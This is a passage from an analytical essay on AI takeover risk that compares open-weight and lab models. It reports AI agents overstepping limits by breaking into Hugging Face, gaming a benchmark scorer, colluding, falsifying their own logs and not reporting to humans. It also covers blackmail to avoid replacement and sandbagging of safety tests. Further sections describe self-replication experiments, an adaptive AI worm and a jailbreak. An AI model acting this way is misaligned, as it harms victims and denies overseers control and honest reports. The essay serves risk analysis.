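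## Whether a model can persist without an operator

In the worked example, the ideologues' agents had a 90% chance of not being stopped in time, because their operators wouldn't want to stop them and the developers couldn't recall the weights. That estimate doesn't account for the police, who could arrest the murderous sect and seize its computers. Its agent would then stop, unless copies were running somewhere else and could keep running without anyone's help.

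### What "autonomous" has to mean

An agent without an operator has to pay for or break into computers, install itself on them, and start running. When owners or police remove it from one machine, it needs others. To become more dangerous over time, it also has to improve. Researchers use the term autonomous replication for a model copying itself to new machines and running there without human help.

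Black, Stickland and colleagues designed RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks, to measure the separate abilities a model would need to persist without an operator. An agent has to obtain resources, copy the model's weights from where they are stored, install them on new computers and stay there for long periods. Open release makes the copying step easy, because an agent built on an open model can download the weights from a public site as often as it needs to, whereas a closed model would have to move an enormous file past its owner's security.

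Some agents may hardly need to move model weights to copy themselves. *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents built with OpenClaw and similar programs consist largely of small text files, about 50 kilobytes in total. Such an agent could copy itself by sending the text to another machine and connecting it to whatever model is available there. The open model GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, about twenty million times as much as the text. This method would suit a sect, since the text would contain its doctrine. But if the copies relied on a closed model, the lab running it could still cut them off.

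An ideological agent could persist most easily, and without hacking, if members of the sect ran copies at home in several countries or rented servers and paid in advance. These copies would survive the arrest of any one member, but they would last only until the other members lost their commitment or the prepaid rent ran out.

### Copying across test networks

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on the separate parts of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI still thought models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

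According to the AI Security Institute, a model that can't do all of RepliBench's component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole sequence. If replication had four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

AISI had also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Anthropic has since reported that Claude agents with conflicting goals attacked one another with self-replicating malware in a test, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, though spreading malware is different from a model copying itself. The murderous sect doesn't need a model that replicates spontaneously, because it can tell its agent to spread.

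In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, showed in a test that AI agents could break into a vulnerable computer, find login details, and start a working copy of a model there, along with the agent software and instructions. The open model Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it copied the weights of a Qwen model rather than its own, so each copy was less capable than Opus. A successful copy could then attack another machine and make another copy.

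Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were not very alarmed. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic, and one expert said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs so much computing power. Both objections are good reasons not to expect the most capable models to spread like a virus, but they apply less to a model that fits on one chip.

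Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested such a model over a longer period. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms exploit a fixed list of flaws, so people can stop them by fixing those flaws. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, although a fix for the flaw it used had been available for months. The worm in the experiment used an open-weight model from 2025 to work out a separate attack for each machine it encountered.

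The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for a week each time. On average, it took full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. In some runs the copies made further copies, up to seven generations from the original. Infected machines with suitable chips ran the model, and those without them sent their requests to the machines that had them. The worm also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended.

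The model couldn't have done this without a lot of help from the software around it. Without such help, small models repeat attacks that have already failed and lose track of which computer they are connected to. Guan and colleagues wrote a program that divided the attack into phases, kept notes and made the model abandon plans that weren't working. They have withheld the program's details, so a sect that wanted the same thing would need people who could reinvent it.

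Their network was also easy for the worm to spread through, because every machine had at least one flaw that the researchers had planted and none ran active defences. The worm did not try to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably treats the result as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. The routes it uses are still vulnerable to ordinary countermeasures, such as dividing a network into separate parts, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and repairing flaws.

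### Fifteen television boxes

Guan's worm still needed some powerful chips. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The paper examines whether a model could instead run on cheap household devices, which their owners rarely monitor.

The researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and connected them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that together the boxes ran Gemma 4, an open Google model with 26 billion weights, at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, generating a thousand tokens (about a page and a half of English) takes 43 minutes.

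In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested whether a model could find a machine, get into it, copy files to it, start a model there and repeat the process. The network had eight simulated Android devices, each with a connection that required no password. GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole sequence. The smaller models couldn't do it unless GLM-5.2 directed them, and they rarely asked a larger model for help, though they could.

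GLM-5.2 is far too large for the simulated devices, however, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device instead of copying itself. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The real television boxes have between one and four gigabytes of memory, so holding GLM-5.2 in memory would take at least 250 of the four-gigabyte boxes.

Small models did better at individual steps. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, could set up a model on eight of nine types of hardware. When each generation left notes for the next, its success rate at this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report. This is a modest form of learning, but notes can also pass on mistakes, as they did when trading agents inherited a portfolio from a model that had drifted from its goal.

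*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, in The Straits Times, reports Anthropic's forecast that small models will be capable of autonomous replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Models that carry their own weights from device to device would follow soon afterwards. The forecast extends a trend in models' abilities, but a more capable model would not speed up the hardware it runs on, such as a television box.

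The researchers call their results an upper bound on what would happen in the real world, since they had removed most of the difficulty of breaking in. They write that there is not yet "a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). However, some cheap boxes do leave the factory with the same unlocked connection, and Centrum.cz describes how the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), exploited it. Properly certified Android devices have several layers of protection.

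Anthropic could also benefit from the warning. It competes with the companies that publish open models, and it has accused Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile and partisan article, argues that the study builds a case for restricting open releases without Anthropic having to ask for a ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has never advocated a ban.

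The conflict of interest is a reason to discount the forecast and the colourful language, such as "digital slime mold", more than the measurements. Both Palisade and Guan's mostly university team had already reported copying experiments, and the critics' best points come from Anthropic's own account of its methods.

Outside opinion is divided. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that can improvise and thought it might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the chance is neither zero nor a certainty. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports all three reactions.

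Ten days after the study, Adrian Saxton described trying a model with one billion weights on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. It followed his three rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list and doesn't exist. One evening with such a small model proves very little, but it illustrates the kind of error that an unsupervised agent would have to notice and correct by itself.

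### When a population grows and when it dies out

Whether such agents could survive depends on how fast they spread compared with how fast people remove them. Suppose the number of copies doubles every T days when nobody interferes, and defenders remove a fraction q of the copies each day. The population each day is then

2^(1/T) × (1 − q)

times what it was the day before. It grows if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The break-even point is q = 1 − 2^(−1/T), where defenders alone would halve the population in exactly the time it takes to double.

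Anthropic expects the number of copies to double in a matter of days, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. The larger of two small models took between 71 and 150 hours, or roughly three to six days, to get a model running, so five days is a plausible doubling time (T). The break-even removal rate, at which the number of copies stays constant, is then about 13% a day. The table starts with 100 copies and uses invented removal rates.

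| Copies removed each day | Copies after 30 days | Copies after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,400 | 105 million |
| 10% | 271 | about 2,800 |
| 15% | 49 | 9 |
| 20% | 8 | fewer than 1 |

A small change in the removal rate decides whether the population grows or shrinks. If 10% of copies are removed each day, the population is 28 times its original size after 100 days, while at 15% it has almost gone. The break-even rate depends on how fast the copies double. It would be 29% a day if they doubled every two days and under 7% if they took ten.

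The outcome in the top row can't happen, because the agents would run out of machines. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Kimwolf controlled more than 1.8 million Android devices. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of about that size could hold 133,000 copies of a model. Starting from 100 copies, the agents would reach 133,000 in 52 days if nobody removed any, and in about seven months if defenders removed 10% a day.

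Real removal rates would change over time. One patch from a manufacturer might eliminate most of the copies overnight, and the rest could be harder to find. Cleaning a machine without patching the flaw achieves little, because another copy can infect it again. People are also slow to clean devices they don't know are infected, and Kimwolf's size suggests that even ordinary malware can spread widely on these boxes. An agent that finds new ways to break in would make patches less effective, though it would have to work them out at less than one token per second.

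Even if every running copy were removed, someone could still download the weights and start the model again. But that would require a person, so the model would not be persisting without an operator.

### From survival to existential danger

Survival alone doesn't make a model an existential risk, since old computer viruses can circulate for years without threatening humanity. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by the research organisation METR, describes how a population of agents outside human control might establish itself and go on to cause serious harm. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden agents. METR nevertheless prioritised testing whether models can adapt and act autonomously in general over a specific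 threshold for replication. That seems right, since those abilities determine what the agents could do once they had spread.

Computing power is the clearest obstacle. Anthropic estimates that all 133,000 copies on a Kimwolf-sized fleet would have, at most, the combined power of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which a small company could rent. Running on household devices would make the agents hard to switch off, but such devices would be poorly suited to running a system that had to outthink the labs' models and the world's security services. To become much more powerful, the agents would have to get into data centres, as Anthropic suggests they might, but staff there monitor what the machines are doing.

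Stolen computers cost an agent nothing, and Guan and colleagues stress that their worm's creator would pay nothing for each new infection. An agent would still need money for things it can't steal over a network, such as laboratory supplies or the services of people who don't know whom they are working for. It might raise that money through fraud. However, none of the copying experiments required an agent to earn anything, let alone support itself for months while banks and police tried to stop it.

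The agents would also need to become more capable. Guan and colleagues did not instruct their worm to improve itself, though it sometimes rewrote its own code to get around obstacles. Training a better model on scattered television boxes seems hopeless, but downloading one is much easier. Open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a population of agents that survived that long might be able to switch to a model as capable as the labs' best were when the agents first spread. The agents would need hardware that could run the new model, and defenders would have had the same months to prepare.

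An agent that improved in this way might not keep its ideology. Its copies could carry the sect's text unchanged from machine to machine, but a new model might interpret the text differently, and agents that can edit their own instructions tend to do so. If some copies spent part of their time on the doctrine and others only looked for new machines, the second kind would spread faster and become more common, even if the sect had not wanted this. The result might be a persistent nuisance that does not pursue human extinction, or a system with some other goal that nobody chose.

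Persistence changes the worked example only slightly. The ideologues' chance of avoiding interference, u, was already 0.9, so even if nobody could ever stop the agents, the total for twenty independent groups would rise only from 1.6% to 1.8%. The effect would be larger if survival gave the agents time to find better models and more powerful computers, which would raise c, their chance of overcoming the defenders. In the experiments so far, the only open model that could complete the cycle was too big for the cheap devices.

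Escape would make more difference for a lab's system. In the example, people have an even chance of stopping one. If it could escape and persist as well as the ideologues' agents, u would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and the three labs' total from 0.75% to about 1.3%. It would first have to get its weights out of the lab, which an open model doesn't have to do because its weights are already public.

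## Misaligned behaviour inside the labs, and who can stop a model

A lab's agent can do harm in the outside world without moving its weights out of the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own computers. Nobody had given them a doctrine or asked them to attack a company. The attack is the best evidence so far on two quantities in the worked example: how likely a commercial system is to pursue something its developer didn't intend, and how likely people are to stop it in time.

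### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

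Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw gives an attacker no way to reach the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared store of software packages, where other agents could see it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what happened next. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 parts of the company's live data-processing system, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers, and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of these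 agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary of the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

The agents didn't need the attack to get full marks. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to make that check, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

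(What the agents "expected" or "wanted" here is what they wrote in their reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do. It may not be a complete account of why they acted.)

Many of the agents were looking for clues about the scorer on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent. It classed 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting carefully. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent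 "wasn't trying to break things".

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered reporting the misbehaviour to a human, but none that reported it.

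### What kind of misalignment this was

The agents were misaligned in the ordinary sense that they pursued goals OpenAI hadn't intended, but those goals were nowhere near as extreme as human extinction. The attack doesn't show that *g*, the chance of a catastrophic goal in the worked example, is high for a lab's system. But it weakens one reason for thinking *g* is low, which is the assumption that a company that wants a well-behaved product will get one.

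It also offers some evidence of instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had a mundane goal, a hacking test, yet 66 of the 100 had a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure. This fits the prediction that AIs will seek power because it is useful for most goals. But the evidence is limited, because the task had told the agents to hack something, and hackers would obviously want access to computers.

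OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one of the relevant training runs went on. Rewarding the model for success was therefore enough to teach it some bad behaviour, without an ideologue training it to misbehave or even the hostile text that produces emergent misalignment in small experiments.

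The number of agents that misbehaved together is perhaps more worrying. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. A takeover might require thousands of copies to misbehave on the same day, which is no longer far-fetched, at least when the copies share a model and a problem.

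The details of the report by Wijk and colleagues warrant caution. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. On the other hand, the report is unflattering to OpenAI, the investigators took no payment, OpenAI twice invited them back to see more data, and they stand by their main conclusions.

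### Other labs, and open models

Anthropic has this problem too. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, its models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during tests. The models hadn't escaped, because Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had given them internet access by mistake. In a similar case, an OpenAI model broke into a real website.

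AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave the models internet access when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone else pointed out that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI said it had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

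This case is harder to excuse than the Hugging Face attack. The models AISI tested had received their usual alignment training, and under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should almost never deceive anyone. The agent may have thought it was in a simulation, but at one point it carried on after noting that it was on "real GitHub".

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. Most of what people know about misbehaving agents therefore concerns closed models. This is weak evidence that open models behave better, because the labs and their evaluators were watching at least some of the time and published what they found. Somebody who runs an open model at home might not notice misbehaviour and has no duty to report it.

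Testing open and closed models in the same situation gives a fairer comparison. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one version, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, a closed model, blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek's open R1 did so in 79%, so publishing the weights made no obvious difference. These models are now old, and Anthropic deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figures don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

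This test did not involve a model with a doctrine, and neither did the newer one in *Pressure Reveals Character*, where open models did somewhat worse on average. Together, the tests suggest that a gentle sect would start with a model at least as prone to misbehave as a lab's. The sect would also be less able than a lab to detect the misbehaviour.

### How long OpenAI took to stop its agents

When a model misbehaves, a lab can notice, halt the model, retrain it, restrict it or decide not to release it. OpenAI eventually did all five to some extent. The slowest step was understanding what its staff had noticed.

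| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes during training | |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team observed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package store | Responders followed an alert to the hacking test and advised that it needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Caused the store to crash | OpenAI found the break-in, made repairs and resumed testing |
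| 8 July | Started a new message board and got back onto the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, connected its agents with the attack and stopped the test |

OpenAI received an alert about the hacking test more than three weeks before it stopped the agents for good, and one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access a month before that. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package store as a message board, but OpenAI says its incident managers didn't appreciate the importance of this in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

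Such delays matter because agents work quickly, and the ability to switch a model off protects the victim only if the lab notices and stops the attack before it does its worst damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from running code on one part of its system to high-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI connected them with the attack about nine days after it began, which was more than fifteen times as long.

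Transformer reports that people took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour in each of the other incidents, and weeks or months in some.

A lab could monitor its agents more closely, but it would have an enormous amount to read. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their analysis of little more than a week of activity used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, so that an agent could appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained such falsifications. The ones the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and they seemed meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But a lab that relies on the records to catch an agent can't assume that the next agent's falsifications will be as easy to spot.

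### Halting, retraining and withholding

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, its staff disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, all in the first hours of 20 July. They stopped the hacking test the same day. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found one more version, still receiving a little traffic, and shut it down too.

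Switching off an agent doesn't remove what it has left behind. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July used a different internal model, but they had found secret keys and working code that earlier agents had left in the package store, so they could start where the others had stopped.

Luck may also have helped. Early on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack.

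Retraining a model is slower and less certain than halting it. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the ways it has seen its models cheat, and it plans to reward them differently. But developers often want a model to find an unexpected shortcut, so it is hard to draw the line in training between an ingenious solution and a forbidden one. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who until recently led AI safety at CAISI, expects developers to keep training more powerful models that take unintended actions in order to succeed.

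Restrictions seem more promising in the short run. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. However, OpenAI ran both tests itself, after the event, when it knew what to look for. The lab's own staff also run models without the restrictions placed on the public versions.

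OpenAI later slowed its wider programme. In August it announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

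This is real restraint, and it must have cost OpenAI a lot of money. It weakens the argument that a commercial lab will never stop. But withholding a model protects only the people outside the lab who would have used it or been harmed by its use. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack.

### The same steps after release

If the agents had instead used an open model on servers rented by a sect, the initial response would hardly have changed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, and told the public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. A victim can cut off an attacker whichever model the attacker uses. Hugging Face also asked Modal, a company that rents out computers, to shut the agents out of a customer's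 system they had taken over, and Modal could have done the same to agents running on downloaded weights.

The two cases differ in what could be done after the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI shut the model down everywhere. In the sect's case, Hugging Face would have had to wait for the police to find an anonymous attacker. Meanwhile, the sect could have tried again from other servers, and anyone else who had downloaded the model could have tried too.

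A developer of open models may never hear about such an attack. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect monitoring, such as checking published modified versions and looking for patterns of abuse in similar closed models. Developers can also try to build identifying marks into a model's output or weights, though these are harder to preserve once other people can alter the model. None of these methods would reveal a copy that was kept private.

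The developer of an open model can also do little with a warning. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 past its restrictions. The model then produced instructions for weapons and, when it still held back from some requests, created an assistant with fewer limits than its own. Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back when CBS News reported the story. Moonshot could have changed the version on its own servers, but not anyone else's copy.

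The developer can publish a corrected model, but this helps only if people install it. A hospital probably would, and a gentle sect might if it heard about the problem and the new version could still preach the way the sect wanted. The murderous sect would keep the old one. Even a well-meaning operator can undo the correction by accident. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Researchers are trying to make safeguards that survive further training, but others have broken some of the best methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

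The developer of an open model can do little to stop it once the weights are published, which is why Z.ai delayed publishing those of GLM-5.3. It first let approved security companies test the model under controlled conditions, then offered it as a service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Until then, Z.ai could stop the model much as OpenAI can stop its own. Because release can't be reversed, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous than developers of closed models would.

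Testing a model before release is sensible, but the tests would have to predict what it will do when other people run it. OpenAI was running its own model in-house, with records of everything the agents did, and still took weeks to understand what they had done.

The person running an open model can usually switch it off. A peaceful sect whose agent had attacked a hospital would presumably shut it down once somebody told them, as OpenAI would, though the sect would have fewer staff and no alarms to alert them. Only a sect that wanted to kill people would want to keep the agent running, so the argument that open models can't be stopped is strongest for the operators who are likely to be rarest.

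### How much the off switch is worth

In the worked example, *u*, the chance that nobody stops a dangerous system in time, was 0.5 for a lab's system and 0.9 for an ideologue's. The events of July suggest that 0.5 is too low for OpenAI, which stopped its agents only after they had done the damage. But those agents were not trying to take over, and OpenAI might have reacted faster to something more alarming than a crashed package store. It has also since promised better monitoring.

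If the three labs improved enough to lower *u* to 0.1, their total would drop from 0.75% to 0.15%, almost as low as the total for twenty ideological groups that share a model. A lab gets this benefit only if it notices trouble and acts on it. The developer of an open model can't get it after release, however careful it is.

At the original values, however, the labs' advantage in stopping a model is modest. An ideologue's agent is 1.8 times as likely as a lab's to go unstopped, while the lab's system is 100 times as likely to be able to overcome its defenders. If those invented numbers are roughly right, the power to recall a model doesn't make up for having the more dangerous one. That power would matter much more if open models caught up in ability, because the labs would lose most of what makes them the larger threat but could still recall their models.

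Better security would help, but it probably won't be enough. Researchers told Axios that stronger controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The labs also have reasons to keep going when they should stop, because halting a test delays a product and a false alarm is embarrassing. On 27 June the responders let the test run. On 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared system, OpenAI started testing again, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The staff had made repairs that seemed adequate, so nobody had to be reckless for this to happen.

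Outsiders can't easily correct such decisions, because a lab runs its newest models internally before anyone else can examine them. Some of its staff can also use versions without the usual limits on hacking. By contrast, thousands of people can test an open model once it is released, but by then nobody can recall it. Transformer notes that the voluntary White House framework for AI reportedly doesn't require a company to run safety tests before it uses a model internally. The model that attacked Hugging Face was only ever used internally.

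## How open release changes the risk from the labs

The worked example treated the ideologues' risk and the labs' risk as independent, but publishing weights changes what the labs do and how well other people understand their systems. A university researcher can examine a downloaded model's internals, find a flaw in the way developers train such models, and help the labs fix it. A lab that loses customers to a cheap open model may also rush its next system. If the labs pose the larger risk, even a small effect on that risk could matter more than anything people do with the open model itself.

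### A trade in expected deaths

In 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its closed model Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Soon afterwards, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open models with the same ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models had it and their safeguards worked well. He nevertheless thought that releasing them would probably do more good than harm.

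Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt estimates that Covid killed around 30 million people and thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. But a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is only 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than Covid. He does expect a few extreme events to account for much of the harm, and he calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

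He would oppose open release at this level if it had no effect on later dangers. He estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that publishing the weights, instead of selling access to the same model, would add that much to the economy. But the risk of AI takeover changes his answer. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes. Open models might lower that figure because researchers outside the companies can retrain them, study their inner workings and use versions that don't refuse requests. The public can also see from them what AI can do.

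Greenblatt doesn't give a break-even point, but his premises imply one. Twenty percent of the world's eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, and the 100,000 deaths from a year of open release are one part in 16,000 of that. If all of the 1.6 billion deaths came from takeovers, reducing the chance of a takeover from 30% to about 29.998% would save as many lives as a year of open release would take. Offsetting five years would require a reduction to about 29.991%. Even if AI were a hundred times less deadly than he thinks, offsetting one year would require cutting its expected deaths by only one part in 160.

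Nobody could measure changes this small. By the same arithmetic, if open release raised the chance of a takeover by two-thousandths of a percentage point, its expected death toll would double. So on his premises the biological deaths hardly affect the answer, which depends almost entirely on whether open release makes a takeover more or less likely.

Greenblatt doesn't fully justify this view in the post, because it depends on difficult estimates of how much the extra research and public awareness would help. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and won't campaign for the releases, but he also thinks people who worry mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against them.

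One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, such as a version of DeepSeek's R1 with eight billion weights. The commenter argued that small models become dangerous in biology later than large ones, and that their developers can leave biology out of the training data without losing many customers. The world could therefore get most of the research benefit from small open models while the largest stayed closed. Others pointed out that researchers did use a Llama model with 70 billion weights and would probably move on to bigger ones, but conceded that further open models might hardly matter.

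This objection doesn't defeat the calculation, since even a 1% chance of cutting AI deaths by 1% would justify a year of release. It is stronger when combined with Greenblatt's own point that open release would have much smaller benefits if the companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. That access could provide much of the same research benefit without the pandemic risk.

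Other commenters thought that open release might make a takeover more likely. One suggested that Covid had left societies more reactive and worse at thinking, so a wave of bioterrorism could impair governments' decisions when they most needed to make good ones about AI. The break-even change is so small that even a slight effect of this kind would reverse the result.

### Warning shots

Open models might also reduce the danger from the labs by causing smaller disasters first. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that the public hates preparing for a threat but reacts strongly, even excessively, once something has happened, as with 9/11, Covid and the Hugging Face attack. He concludes that campaigners should save their effort for dangers whose first sign would come too late. He thinks an AI takeover is one, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions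 until it was sure of winning, as Japan tried to do before Pearl Harbor.

Alexander expects that criminals with open models won't wait and will do billions of dollars of damage by hacking. He thinks governments would then panic and ban open weights, long before the internet collapsed. He doubts open models can last and is neutral about them for now, partly because he thinks safety campaigners would use up their political goodwill pushing for a ban and still lose.

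Some people who worry about existential risk think a steady supply of open models is useful. They argue that bad actors will try to put each new release to the worst uses they can think of, so everyone learns what a model of that ability can do while it is still too weak to end the world. A lab's internal model isn't tested this way, and its abilities can grow for months with only the staff watching. The first serious accident may then involve a system far more dangerous than anything lawmakers anticipated.

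The lag between open models and the labs' models limits how much this helps. Open models are four to seven months behind, so by the time criminals demonstrate an ability, the labs will have had it for about half a year and moved on to more capable models. The demonstration also shows what models can do, but not whether a particular lab's model is waiting for an opportunity. A wave of hacking might persuade governments to inspect the labs, but it wouldn't help inspectors recognise a model that was hiding its misalignment.

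A misaligned model might use open release to escape. One of Greenblatt's commenters describes a powerful model that deliberately does badly in its developer's safety tests, which leads the developer to publish the weights. The model could then spread without having to break out.

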